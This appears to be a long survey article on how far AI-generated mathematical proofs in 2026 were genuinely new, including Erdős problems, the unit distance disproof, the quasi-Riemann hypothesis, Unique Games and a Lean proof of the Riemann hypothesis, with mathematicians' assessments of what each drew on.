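Here q is the sketch's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is the number of times the program has picked it, and T is the total number of picks. If T is 900, a sketch with a rating of 0.9 and 99 picks scores 0.96, while one with a rating of 0.5 and 9 picks scores 1.1, so the program tries the lower-rated sketch next. These ratings are only a language model's assessments of unfinished proofs, unlike a Go network's evaluations.

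### One of its proofs

Erdős problem 138 concerns evenly spaced numbers, such as 3, 7 and 11. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N for which every way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to N red or blue gives k evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. W(3) is 9. Colouring 1 to 8 in the pattern red, red, blue, blue, red, red, blue, blue gives no three evenly spaced numbers of the same colour, but every colouring of 1 to 9 does.

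One version of the problem asks whether the difference between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit. The agent proved that it does, because the difference is always at least k:

1. Take a colouring of the numbers below W(k) that has no k evenly spaced numbers of one colour. The definition of W(k) guarantees that one exists.
2. Add the next k numbers one at a time. Colour each one red, unless that would complete k + 1 evenly spaced red numbers, in which case colour it blue.
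3. This fails only if some new number n would complete a run of k + 1 in either colour. In that case k red numbers lead up to n in steps of some size r, and k blue numbers lead up to it in steps of some size b.
4. The original colouring has no run of k, so each of these runs includes a new number. There are only k new numbers, counting n, so r and b are at most k − 1.
5. Going back b steps along the red run leads to n − rb, and so does going back r steps along the blue run. That number would have to be both red and blue, which is impossible.

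With steps of 2 and 3, for example, both runs contain n − 6. The colouring can therefore always continue for k more numbers, so W(k + 1) is at least W(k) + k. This bound is weak (for k = 3 it shows only that W(4) is at least 12, and W(4) is 35), but it is enough to answer the question.

This proof counts as recombination on the four-step scale because the agent combined a standard method, colouring numbers one at a time by a fixed rule, with a neat piece of arithmetic. Few people had probably looked hard at this version of the problem, since the argument is so short.

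### A simpler agent, and the cost

The team also tried a much simpler agent on the nine solved statements. Gemini edits a Lean file, reads the error messages and tries again, leaving notes in the file for its next session. It doesn't use AlphaProof or ratings. This simple loop proved all nine. It cost two to five times as much as the full agent on problems 125 and 138, but about half as much on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the simple loop with smaller Gemini models proved any of the nine.

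Most of the system's strength therefore seems to come from a strong language model that can read Lean's error messages. But the team tested the simple loop only on statements the full agent had already solved, so the comparison does not show how many of the 353 the loop would have solved by itself.

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per solved problem, but that figure leaves out the 344 failures. If every attempt had cost $300, the total would have been nearly $12,000 for each of the nine successes.

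### What the nine results settled

The nine statements belong to seven numbered problems, because two of the problems had two parts. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count four of the seven (26, 125, 152 and 846) as unambiguously resolved. The last column below combines their remarks with those of Tsoukalas and colleagues.

| Problem | What the agent proved | Qualification |
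|---|---|---|
| 12 | Two of three questions about large sets in which no number divides the sum of two larger ones | A small change to a construction in the original 1970 paper also answers both. The third question is open. |
| 26 | A counterexample to a weaker form of the conjecture | Another mathematician had already refuted the original form. |
| 125 | Certain sums of two numbers, one with only 0s and 1s in base 3 and the other in base 4, have a lower density of zero | The upper density is still unknown. |
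| 138 | The difference between successive van der Waerden numbers grows without limit | The main question, about how fast the numbers themselves grow, was still open in September 2026. |
| 152 | In a set whose pairs all have different sums, the number of sums with no neighbouring sum grows with the set | None |
| 741 | Two questions about splitting a set in two | The answer to the first depends on what Erdős meant by "density". |
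| 846 | A counterexample about points in the plane with no three on a line | It also follows from an earlier argument by three mathematicians, and an OpenAI model found it independently. |

The solution to Problem 12 comes closest to retrieval from earlier work. Several mathematicians had published partial results, although the paper that posed the problem already contained most of what they needed. The agent built its own sets from prime numbers and remainders rather than copying a proof, but the answer could have been found easily at any time in the previous fifty years or more.

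The OEIS results are harder to assess because few people have worked on those conjectures. One conjecture gives a formula for the approximate number of subsets of the whole numbers from 1 to n whose average is a whole number. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that much of the work was in guessing the formula, which a person had done. Adamczewski and Bloom say the mathematical significance of the OEIS conjectures is uncertain.

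### Aristotle, Axiom and other Lean systems

In January 2026 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price got an argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro that solved Erdős problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. Aristotle, the prover built by the start-up Harmonic, turned that argument into a Lean proof. Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-5.2 Pro made little progress when Barreto and Price told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make problems sound easier than they were.

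*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* describes its result as the first recognised case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem with no earlier solution found. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, agreed that it was a milestone but noted that the system had received some feedback on its first attempt. He added that the literature contained similar results with similar proofs, and he saw the solution as another case of AI applying existing methods, which makes it recombination as well.

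Other Lean systems mainly check mathematics that already exists. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that wrote about 27,000 lines of Lean to verify seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems. AI had helped to find the proofs of those theorems. Errors are common without such checks. DeepMind's researchers graded 200 of Gemini's proposed solutions to Erdős problems and found only 6.5 per cent "meaningfully correct".

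In November 2026 the start-up Axiom Math announced four much larger formalizations. One covers the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Johan Commelin, director of the Mathlib Initiative, says Axiom has "done impressive things". The company says it also found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. The formalizations are a major service to mathematics, but the theorems were already known. In September Anthropic had formalized another known theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem, using a group of AI agents that took 11 days.

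### When an "open" problem already has an answer

Bloom started his website in 2023 to keep track of Erdős's questions, which were scattered over more than 1,000 papers. He lists a problem as open when he knows of no solution, so the label depends on what he and his readers have found. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved", and some of them had been solved years earlier.

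Language models then made it much easier to find forgotten papers. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one problem and got a reference to an existing solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found complete solutions to nine more problems in the literature, and partial solutions to eleven. AI helped move about 100 problems to "solved" in the months after October 2025, mostly through searches like these.

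Tao set up a public wiki that sorts AI contributions by how much people helped and whether similar work already existed. The counts below go up to 30 June 2026 and come from *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey Tao co-wrote. "Mostly AI" means the wiki lists the human contribution as not significant.

| Category | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| Mostly AI, no comparable work found | 57 |
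| Mostly AI, comparable work found afterwards | 24 |
| Mostly AI, building on work known beforehand | 37 |
| People and AI together | 116 |
| AI search of the literature | 77 |
| Formalization of a proof or result | 184 |

In the first two categories, nobody knew of comparable work when the AI produced its result. People later found such work for 24 of these 81 problems, or about 30 per cent, and further searches can only raise that share. The figures are not success rates, because the wiki includes partial and incorrect results and does not record how many problems people tried. A problem can also appear in more than one category.

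Even careful counts of new solutions differ. Jiang and colleagues credit DeepMind's January study of 700 problems with five apparently new solutions, while Feng and colleagues counted four.

### Misstated and neglected problems

Some Lean versions of Erdős problems, like the faulty contest problems in miniF2F, miss the intended meaning. Problem 741 asks whether a set whose sums have positive density can always be split into two parts whose sums also have positive density. The first Lean version used a strict definition of density, and the agent disproved that version. Bloom then suggested that Erdős had probably meant a looser definition, called upper density. The team changed the statement, and the agent proved that the answer is yes.

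In that case a person noticed the problem, but other errors can go unnoticed. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of five collections of Lean problems that confirmed 398 defects by computer, including false statements and theorems that were true only for trivial reasons. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their agents helped detect such mistakes, since an unexpectedly easy proof can mean the statement is wrong.

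Other problems were correctly stated but had attracted little attention. Bloom says that many of the problems AI solved had been forgotten until his site made them popular, and that their solutions were simple modifications of well-known techniques. He makes exceptions for three well-studied problems that he says were famous in their fields, including the unit distance conjecture.

Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI tested AI on problems that people had tried hard to solve. Bloom chose 68 conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person had found it. Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and no internet access, and had to produce a Lean proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none.

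Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five and the cost to more than $220,000. One of the five was Erdős's problem 1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>n</sup>, where n is the size of the set.

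These results are less likely to be forgotten solutions, because specialists had worked on most of the problems for decades. Astra's work on conjecture 74 also suggests this. It disproved the conjecture in all six attempts, and on a first reading Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among them. A model recalling one hidden proof would more likely have given the same argument each time.

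Solutions to problems on the list have since become more common. Epoch AI (2026) reported in the autumn that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems since August.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and the dispute over credit

A literature search cannot settle where the best-known Lean-checked result of 2026 came from, because its possible source was unpublished.

On 8 September OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water flow. The proof constructs a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth outside force, speeds up without limit in a finite time. This is one of the answers that the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts for its Millennium Prize problem on the equations. The proof does not cover fluids with no outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and writing and checking it in Lean took another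 17 hours.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on a closely related problem. They had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to help prove a similar breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had put drafts of their work into Codex. He asked OpenAI whether its new model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. According to him, the company first answered that the model did not "look up" user data and did not immediately reply when he asked about training. He did not accuse OpenAI of using the drafts, and said, "I do not know what their model did, or how."

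OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and that these helped persuade it to try its model on the problems still open. It later realised that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI says it concentrated on Navier–Stokes because its own agents had got a promising result on the Euler equations. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It also says that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

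The Lean proof cannot help decide between these accounts, because it would be valid whatever the agents had seen. Outsiders cannot rerun the search either, since OpenAI has not released the model. Even on OpenAI's account, the rumours played a part by suggesting that problems this difficult were within reach. On 11 September the Clay Institute described the problem as "apparently" settled and said it would take its time assigning credit.

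## What mathematicians found when they took AI proofs apart

Several of the most important AI proofs of 2026 came from general reasoning models rather than dedicated Lean provers. They are still good evidence on novelty because experts have traced the origins of their ideas, which a Lean check cannot do.

The fullest record concerns the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved his conjecture about it. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics and was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Nine mathematicians examined the result. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, followed by a separate comment from each of the nine.

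### The problem and Erdős's grid

The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs. A grid of unit squares gives about 2n, because nearly every point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Erdős did better by choosing a different distance as the unit. In a grid of whole-number points, only four points lie at distance 1 from a given point, but twelve lie at distance 5. Four of these are straight up, down, left or right, and the other eight are steps such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3). If the grid shrinks by a factor of five, all twelve are one unit away. At distance √65 there are 16 such points, and at √1105 there are 32. 65 (5 × 13) and 1105 (5 × 13 × 17) work well because they are products of different primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each further prime of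 this kind doubles the number of points at that distance.

A longer distance needs a larger grid, however, so the number of neighbours grows slowly compared with the number of points. Erdős's grid gives at least

n<sup>1 + c/log log n</sup>

pairs, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, though extremely slowly. When n is 10<sup>100</sup>, log log n is still only about 5.4.

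Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any fixed ε above zero, every large enough set of n points would have fewer than n<sup>1 + ε</sup> pairs. The best proven limit, a constant times n<sup>4/3</sup>, is much higher and dates from 1984. Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

### Letting the field grow

The model's construction generalises Erdős's grid. The grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. These belong to a number field, a system of numbers made by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the ordinary fractions. The degree of a field is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its elements. This field has degree 2, because each element can be written as a + bi with a and b fractions.

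Two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. Dividing a number by its complex conjugate, the same number with the sign of i reversed, always gives such a difference. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and

(2 + i) / (2 − i) = (3 + 4i) / 5,

which is a step of exactly one unit, 3/5 across and 4/5 up. The prime 5 supplies this step because it splits into two conjugate factors in the field.

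Erdős got more steps by using more primes in this one field. The model instead fixed the primes and let the degree of the field grow without bound. In a suitable field of degree 2f, one ordinary prime splits into f pairs of conjugate factors. Each pair offers a choice of factor, so a single prime can give at least 2<sup>f</sup> combinations. The denominators of the resulting steps do not grow with f.

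The points then come from the field as follows.

1. Each element of the field has f complex coordinates, so it can be pictured as a point in f separate planes at once. The model used CM fields, in which an element with absolute value 1 in one plane has absolute value 1 in all of them.
2. Take elements with a fixed denominator, and keep those whose position in every plane lies within a fixed radius R. Only finitely many elements qualify.
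3. Adding a unit step moves an element by exactly one unit in each plane. An element within radius R − 1 therefore stays within R, whichever step it takes, and so forms a pair with as many others as there are steps.
4. Now keep only one of the planes. No two elements land on the same point there, and every pair from the previous stage is still one unit apart.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that this gives 100<sup>f</sup> points and 110<sup>f</sup> pairs. There are then about 2.6 pairs per point when f is 10, and nearly 14,000 when f is 100. If n is the number of points, the number of pairs is always about n<sup>1.02</sup>, because log 110 / log 100 is about 1.02. Erdős conjectured that the exponent cannot stay above 1 by a fixed amount as n grows.

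Two other quantities, the field's class number and its discriminant, can reduce the count. The factors of a prime in a large field are often "ideals", which behave like factors but need not be actual numbers. The class number is the number of kinds of ideal, and a large class number leaves fewer usable steps. The discriminant measures how thinly the field's elements are spread, so a large one leaves fewer points within the radius. Both can easily grow too fast. But in 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build an infinite tower of fields, each inside the next, in which the discriminant grows only like a constant raised to the power of the degree. This also limits the class number, so the number of unit steps can grow faster than both.

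OpenAI's original proof gave no value for the exponent. Alon and colleagues got an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, using a tower built from the primes up to 17 and taking all their unit steps from the prime 101. This refutes the conjecture, but the number of points would need about 5 × 10<sup>36</sup> digits before the extra factor reached two. Will Sawin of Princeton, one of the nine, soon raised the exponent to 1.014, which makes the extra factor reach two at about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> points. The true exponent lies between 1.014 and 4/3.

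### What was old and what was new

Nearly every part of the proof has an ancestor, as Alon and colleagues show.

| Ingredient | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| Unit distances from a number field | Erdős's grid, in the field of degree 2 |
| Counting elements of absolute value 1 | Several papers, for a fixed CM field |
| Using primes that split, and the class number, to produce actual numbers | Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, 2007, for a different purpose |
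| Infinite towers with controlled discriminants | Golod and Shafarevich, 1964 |
| Towers in which infinitely many primes split completely | Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna, 2021 |
| Point patterns from such towers | Error-correcting codes and sphere packing, since the 1980s |
| Letting the degree grow in the unit distance problem | None found |

Only the last step was new, and even that had precedents in other problems, including Venkatesh's work on packing spheres in high dimensions. A construction using ever more coordinates is less obvious in the unit distance problem, which concerns a flat plane, than in those problems, which already involve many dimensions.

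The model's version of the proof was more complicated than necessary. It used many primes once each, which required a careful balance between the number of primes and the size of the discriminant. After reading it, Sawin noticed that one prime raised to a high power would be enough. The model also used a kind of tower that is slightly harder to work with, apparently because of "nuisances" noted in its reasoning about the simpler kind. These unnecessary complications are evidence against the idea that it copied a finished proof from its training data.

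OpenAI published an abridged record of the model's reasoning, which shows how the model reached the idea. The record includes the observation that the best arrangements might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, that this might be "a source of possible counterexamples", and that number fields therefore "deserve a closer look".

### Why people had missed it

Noga Alon of Princeton believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. But most of them worked on proving the conjecture. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, lists four things that had to come together in one good mathematician:

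- spending a lot of time on the problem
- seriously trying to disprove what Erdős believed
- expecting other number fields to be worth exploring
- knowing enough about towers of fields to see that existing theory would finish the job.

Each of these is rare, and Bloom thinks the combination explains the delay. His co-authors' backgrounds support the last point. Two of the number theorists, Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, had not heard of the problem before they saw the solution. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had seen it on Bloom's website but knew little of its history. He finds this uncomfortable, because it suggests that mathematicians have missed some good results through specialisation.

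Jacob Tsimerman, also at Toronto, came closest to the construction. He had briefly looked for a counterexample using a sequence of number fields, but kept their degree bounded. He also thought of letting the degree increase, which he describes as "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. He says it is hard to keep any intuition while so many quantities change at once. Someone trying it must choose the size of the primes and the radius, and how far the primes split, and a bad choice can hide a good idea. Tsimerman suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can explore such constructions for longer without getting overwhelmed.

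Sawin adds a mathematical reason. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick another field, keep it fixed, and let the radius grow. With the best choice of primes, this gives the same growth as Erdős's grid, whatever the field. If fields of higher degree had given slightly better results, someone might have tried a sequence of them, but the improvement appears only when the radius stays fixed and the degree grows.

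Wood, who is at Harvard, thinks mathematicians missed the counterexample mainly for lack of attention. She believes that if the same experts had met a month earlier to look for one, they would have found it in about the time they spent studying the model's. Nobody can test this now. Tsimerman's attempt is slight evidence against it, since he knew the relevant theory and was looking for a counterexample, though he did not spend long on it. Wood's hypothetical group would also have the advantage of knowing that the conjecture is false and that number theorists are the right people to ask.

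### How large was the idea?

Timothy Gowers tries to measure how much information of this kind an expert would need. He proposes judging a proof by the shortest series of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. One rough formula for the difficulty is

2<sup>k</sup> + t,

where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the experts then need. The first term is there because someone without the hints could try every possible series. Ten bits of hints, for example, replace a search through 1,024 possibilities.

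For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample. This is only one bit of information, but he gives it extra weight because it would have surprised most people, including him. Another hint is to generalise the standard construction. A third, from Sawin, is to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2015 proof of a related Erdős conjecture. That proof brought several unexpected tools into geometry.

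He had first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof seemed to require a major new idea. Bloom was also a little less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and a natural extension of Erdős's own.

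Shankar, also at Toronto, gives the model more credit. He calls the proof very "human" but extremely ingenious, and concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. He bases this on the model's reasoning record, which shows that it spent most of its effort trying to disprove the conjecture and ran quickly through ideas from many fields. Once it reached the crucial idea, it worked methodically towards the proof. This fits Gowers's picture of trying many things, but the methodical work after that looks less like luck. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives the model less credit, describing the result as a clever application of existing ideas and the next step in a steady progression.

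We can also judge an idea by whether it helps with other problems. Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof improves mathematicians' understanding of geometry. It shows that number theory is more useful for such problems than anyone suspected, but it contains no new geometric tools. Sawin found serious obstacles to applying the idea to two related problems, the number of distinct distances among points in the plane and unit distances in three dimensions. In the distinct distances problem, each useful prime improves the count only by a factor of 1 + 1/N, where N is the prime's size in the field. When N is 101, that factor is about 1.01, which is too small to make up for the growth of the discriminant.

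Wood and Victor Wang, a number theorist in Taiwan, raise the question of credit, because the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work. Readers would normally assume that a person who omitted such references did not know the work, but a language model has in some sense absorbed all of it. Wang says the reasoning record suggests that the model used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, and he asks whether they expected an AI company to profit from their papers. Wood also warns that the result does not show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong.

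On the four-step scale, the disproof is recombination, because it joins Erdős's construction to existing theory about towers of fields. It is also a departure from human practice. Mathematicians with the right training could have let the degree of the fields grow, and Tsimerman's account shows that at least one of them thought of doing so but avoided it. Much as with move 37, a machine took a familiar technique further than experts thought worthwhile. But Go professionals had judged the high shoulder hit to be bad, whereas most people working on unit distances had never considered fields of growing degree. The proof does not reach the fourth step, because its answer, like Erdős's, is a set of points from a number field.

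### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 included a much more consequential result. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for suitable s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

and which mathematicians can extend to nearly all complex numbers s. The values of s where the function equals zero control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from some well-understood ones, all the zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis says that the real part is always exactly 1/2. (In November Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved a more general form of the hypothesis, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.)

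The quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that the zeros stay a fixed distance from real part 1. Before October, nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's main theorem excludes every zero with a real part above 7/8. According to *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026), the theorem also covers a large group of related functions, including all the Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …

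The theorem limits the error in the standard formula for the approximate number of primes up to x. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the formula is off by at most about x<sup>7/8</sup>, while the full hypothesis would give x<sup>1/2</sup>. There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> primes up to 10<sup>24</sup>, and the two limits on the error there are 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup>.

Mathematicians had long expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The AI proof did not need them, and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology described it as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". In the same article, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called the implications of the result "staggering", because most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis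 already follow from this weaker version.

Dunn and Radziwiłł had developed some of those ideas themselves while studying cubic Gauss sums. These are sums of wave-like terms built from cubes, and each sum lies between −1 and 1 after rescaling. If they were spread evenly, N of them would add up to roughly √N. According to Quanta Magazine (2022), the mathematician Samuel Patterson instead found a total of around N<sup>5/6</sup>, which for a million sums is 100,000 instead of 1,000. Dunn and Radziwiłł's work explained why the values, which behave almost randomly, are biased slightly towards the positive side.

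The connection to the zeta function runs through the Möbius function, μ(n). It is +1 if n is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if the number of primes is odd, and 0 if any prime repeats. So μ(6) is +1, μ(30) is −1 and μ(12) is 0. Proving the quasi-Riemann hypothesis amounts to showing that the positive and negative values nearly cancel, so that the first N of them add up to at most about N<sup>θ</sup> for some θ below 1. Xie, whose survey of OpenAI's release relied on AI readings of the papers, outlines the argument:

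1. Place the Möbius sum in a large family of similar sums, with weights that depend on sixth powers. The family contains many near-copies of the original sum, so a good bound on the family's average also limits the original.
2. Apply a standard transformation to the family. This produces Gauss sums for sixth powers, and a known identity then absorbs μ into cubic Gauss sums.
3. These cubic sums are the coefficients of a function that Tomio Kubota and Patterson studied in the 1970s. The function has a symmetry that turns the weights based on sixth powers into weights based on squares.
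4. Use an existing inequality for weights based on squares. The corresponding inequality for sixth powers would have been too weak.

Each of these tools was available. Xie found no earlier use of the symmetry in step 3 to bound a Möbius sum, and graded the overall plan as a combination "leaning new". This agrees well with Dunn's description and helps explain his surprise. He said in Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* that he had not expected to see his tools in the proof. Dunn knew the tools as well as anyone, so the difficulty was seeing that they applied here.

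OpenAI's longer paper is 199 pages long. A second paper, which people edited, excludes zeros only above 11/12, and Dunn said in October that he believed it was correct. Within weeks, others had evidently understood the method well enough to redesign it. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) strengthened the bound. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) uses the Gaussian integers and gets a much weaker bound, 599/600, from a shorter argument. Its author supplied the idea, a publicly available OpenAI model wrote the first proof, and the author improved it.

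The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis combines existing concepts, and is perhaps the most powerful example of such recombination so far. The case for calling it a departure from human practice is weaker than for the unit distance disproof. Number theorists expected to need new concepts, which may have discouraged them from combining old ones, but none has described considering this route and deciding against it.

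### Unique Games and a code nobody recognised

Gowers had predicted in May that AI would soon produce solutions that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, from the same October release, may be one of them.

In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other, as in "x minus y leaves remainder 3 when divided by 10". If all the constraints can hold together, it is easy to find a solution by guessing the value of one variable, following the constraints to the others, and trying again if the guess fails. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes intractable once a few constraints have to fail. Given enough possible values, it would be NP-hard even to tell a game in which 99 per cent of the constraints can hold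 from one in which at most 1 per cent can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked towards a proof for most of her career. On the night of the release, she sent messages about it to her husband, Aaronson, who published them in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She described the code as "some alien craziness" with a recursive construction, and said it was neither of the two that researchers usually try. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI model to extract the properties of the code.

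A code here is a way of writing an answer as a much longer table, so that checking a few random places shows whether the table is genuine. A noise test compares places that differ by a small random change. The test must accept genuine tables almost every time and still reject false ones, and with known codes it did not do both well enough to prove the conjecture.

According to Xie, the new code uses a function on long strings of bits and a rule for altering the strings at random. An alteration rarely changes the function's value, so a genuine table nearly always passes. But any sufficiently rich collection of linear functions detects the alteration at least one time in eight, so any table that passes must be simple enough for an existing theorem to handle. In 2018 Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose, but could not fit them into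 a full proof. The AI proof keeps the simpler test and changes the rule for altering the strings.

Xie grades this device as "new" and the rest of the proof as largely a reuse of earlier theorems. Moshkovitz's reaction is consistent with Xie's grade for the device, and she is a far better judge of what is familiar in her field than a survey based on AI readings. But she wrote within hours of the release, when, as Aaronson noted, apparently no human had yet understood the proof. An unfamiliar construction in a badly written paper can look stranger than it is. She also still suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist.

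Human researchers were also inventing codes for closely related problems. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result after hearing rumours of the AI proof. They were Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students, according to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), and they had used a new error-correcting code to prove a weaker statement related to the conjecture.

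Researchers already knew that a suitable code with a suitable noise test would settle the conjecture, so this code is a new example of a kind of object they were looking for. Its parts, including quadratic expressions and the lines of a finite geometry, were also familiar. The code therefore falls short of a new concept by the test used for Turing and Galois, and the proof as a whole is recombination with one unusually original part. The proof is still a stronger candidate for the fourth step of the scale than the other two, and would be stronger still if experts who have fully understood the code find that its recursive design cannot be reduced to methods they already had.

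### Higher ranks from an established technique

AI-assisted searches for elliptic curves with high rank give a much plainer result. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as

y² = x³ + 17.

The points (−2, 3) and (−1, 4) lie on this curve. The straight line through them meets it again at (4, 9), which is another solution in whole numbers. Rational points are those whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. For any such equation, drawing lines through known rational points keeps producing more. The rank is roughly the number of independent points needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set. This curve has rank 2. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily large.

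In 2024 the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve with rank at least 29. AI-assisted searches have since broken that record by extending a technique Elkies introduced in 2006. He built a family of curves, nearly all of which have high rank, then searched it for members with additional independent points.

The searches achieved their goal of finding a curve of higher rank. Because the record curves are new, this is a modest kind of recombination rather than retrieval. Computing power and better searching improved the results of a method people had already designed.

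## The Riemann hypothesis: a Lean proof nobody yet understands

Mathematicians could read the unit distance and quasi-Riemann proofs and trace where their ideas came from. They cannot yet do this for the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released on 20 November 2026. He had found it with an unreleased version of Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. Specialists confirmed within a day that it was correct. Two weeks later mathematicians were still trying to make sense of it, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

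### The hypothesis and the primes

The sum that defines the zeta function runs over all whole numbers. Leonhard Euler found that a product over the primes gives the same value:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2<sup>−s</sup>) × 1/(1 − 3<sup>−s</sup>) × 1/(1 − 5<sup>−s</sup>) × …

When s is 2, the sum is about 1.645. The factors for 2, 3 and 5 are 4/3, 9/8 and 25/24, which multiply to 1.5625. Including more primes brings the product closer to 1.645. In *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, Dunn (2026) explains, with the help of an AI model, that the sum equals the product over all primes because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way.

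Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on the critical line, where the real part of s is 1/2. Mathlib's exact version, quoted in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, as well as 1. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and their conclusions now all hold.

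### A partial result in August

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner, whose messages were mostly encouragement, told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (subordinate copies of itself). Two of them developed the main ideas, while 30 tried to find new ones and failed.

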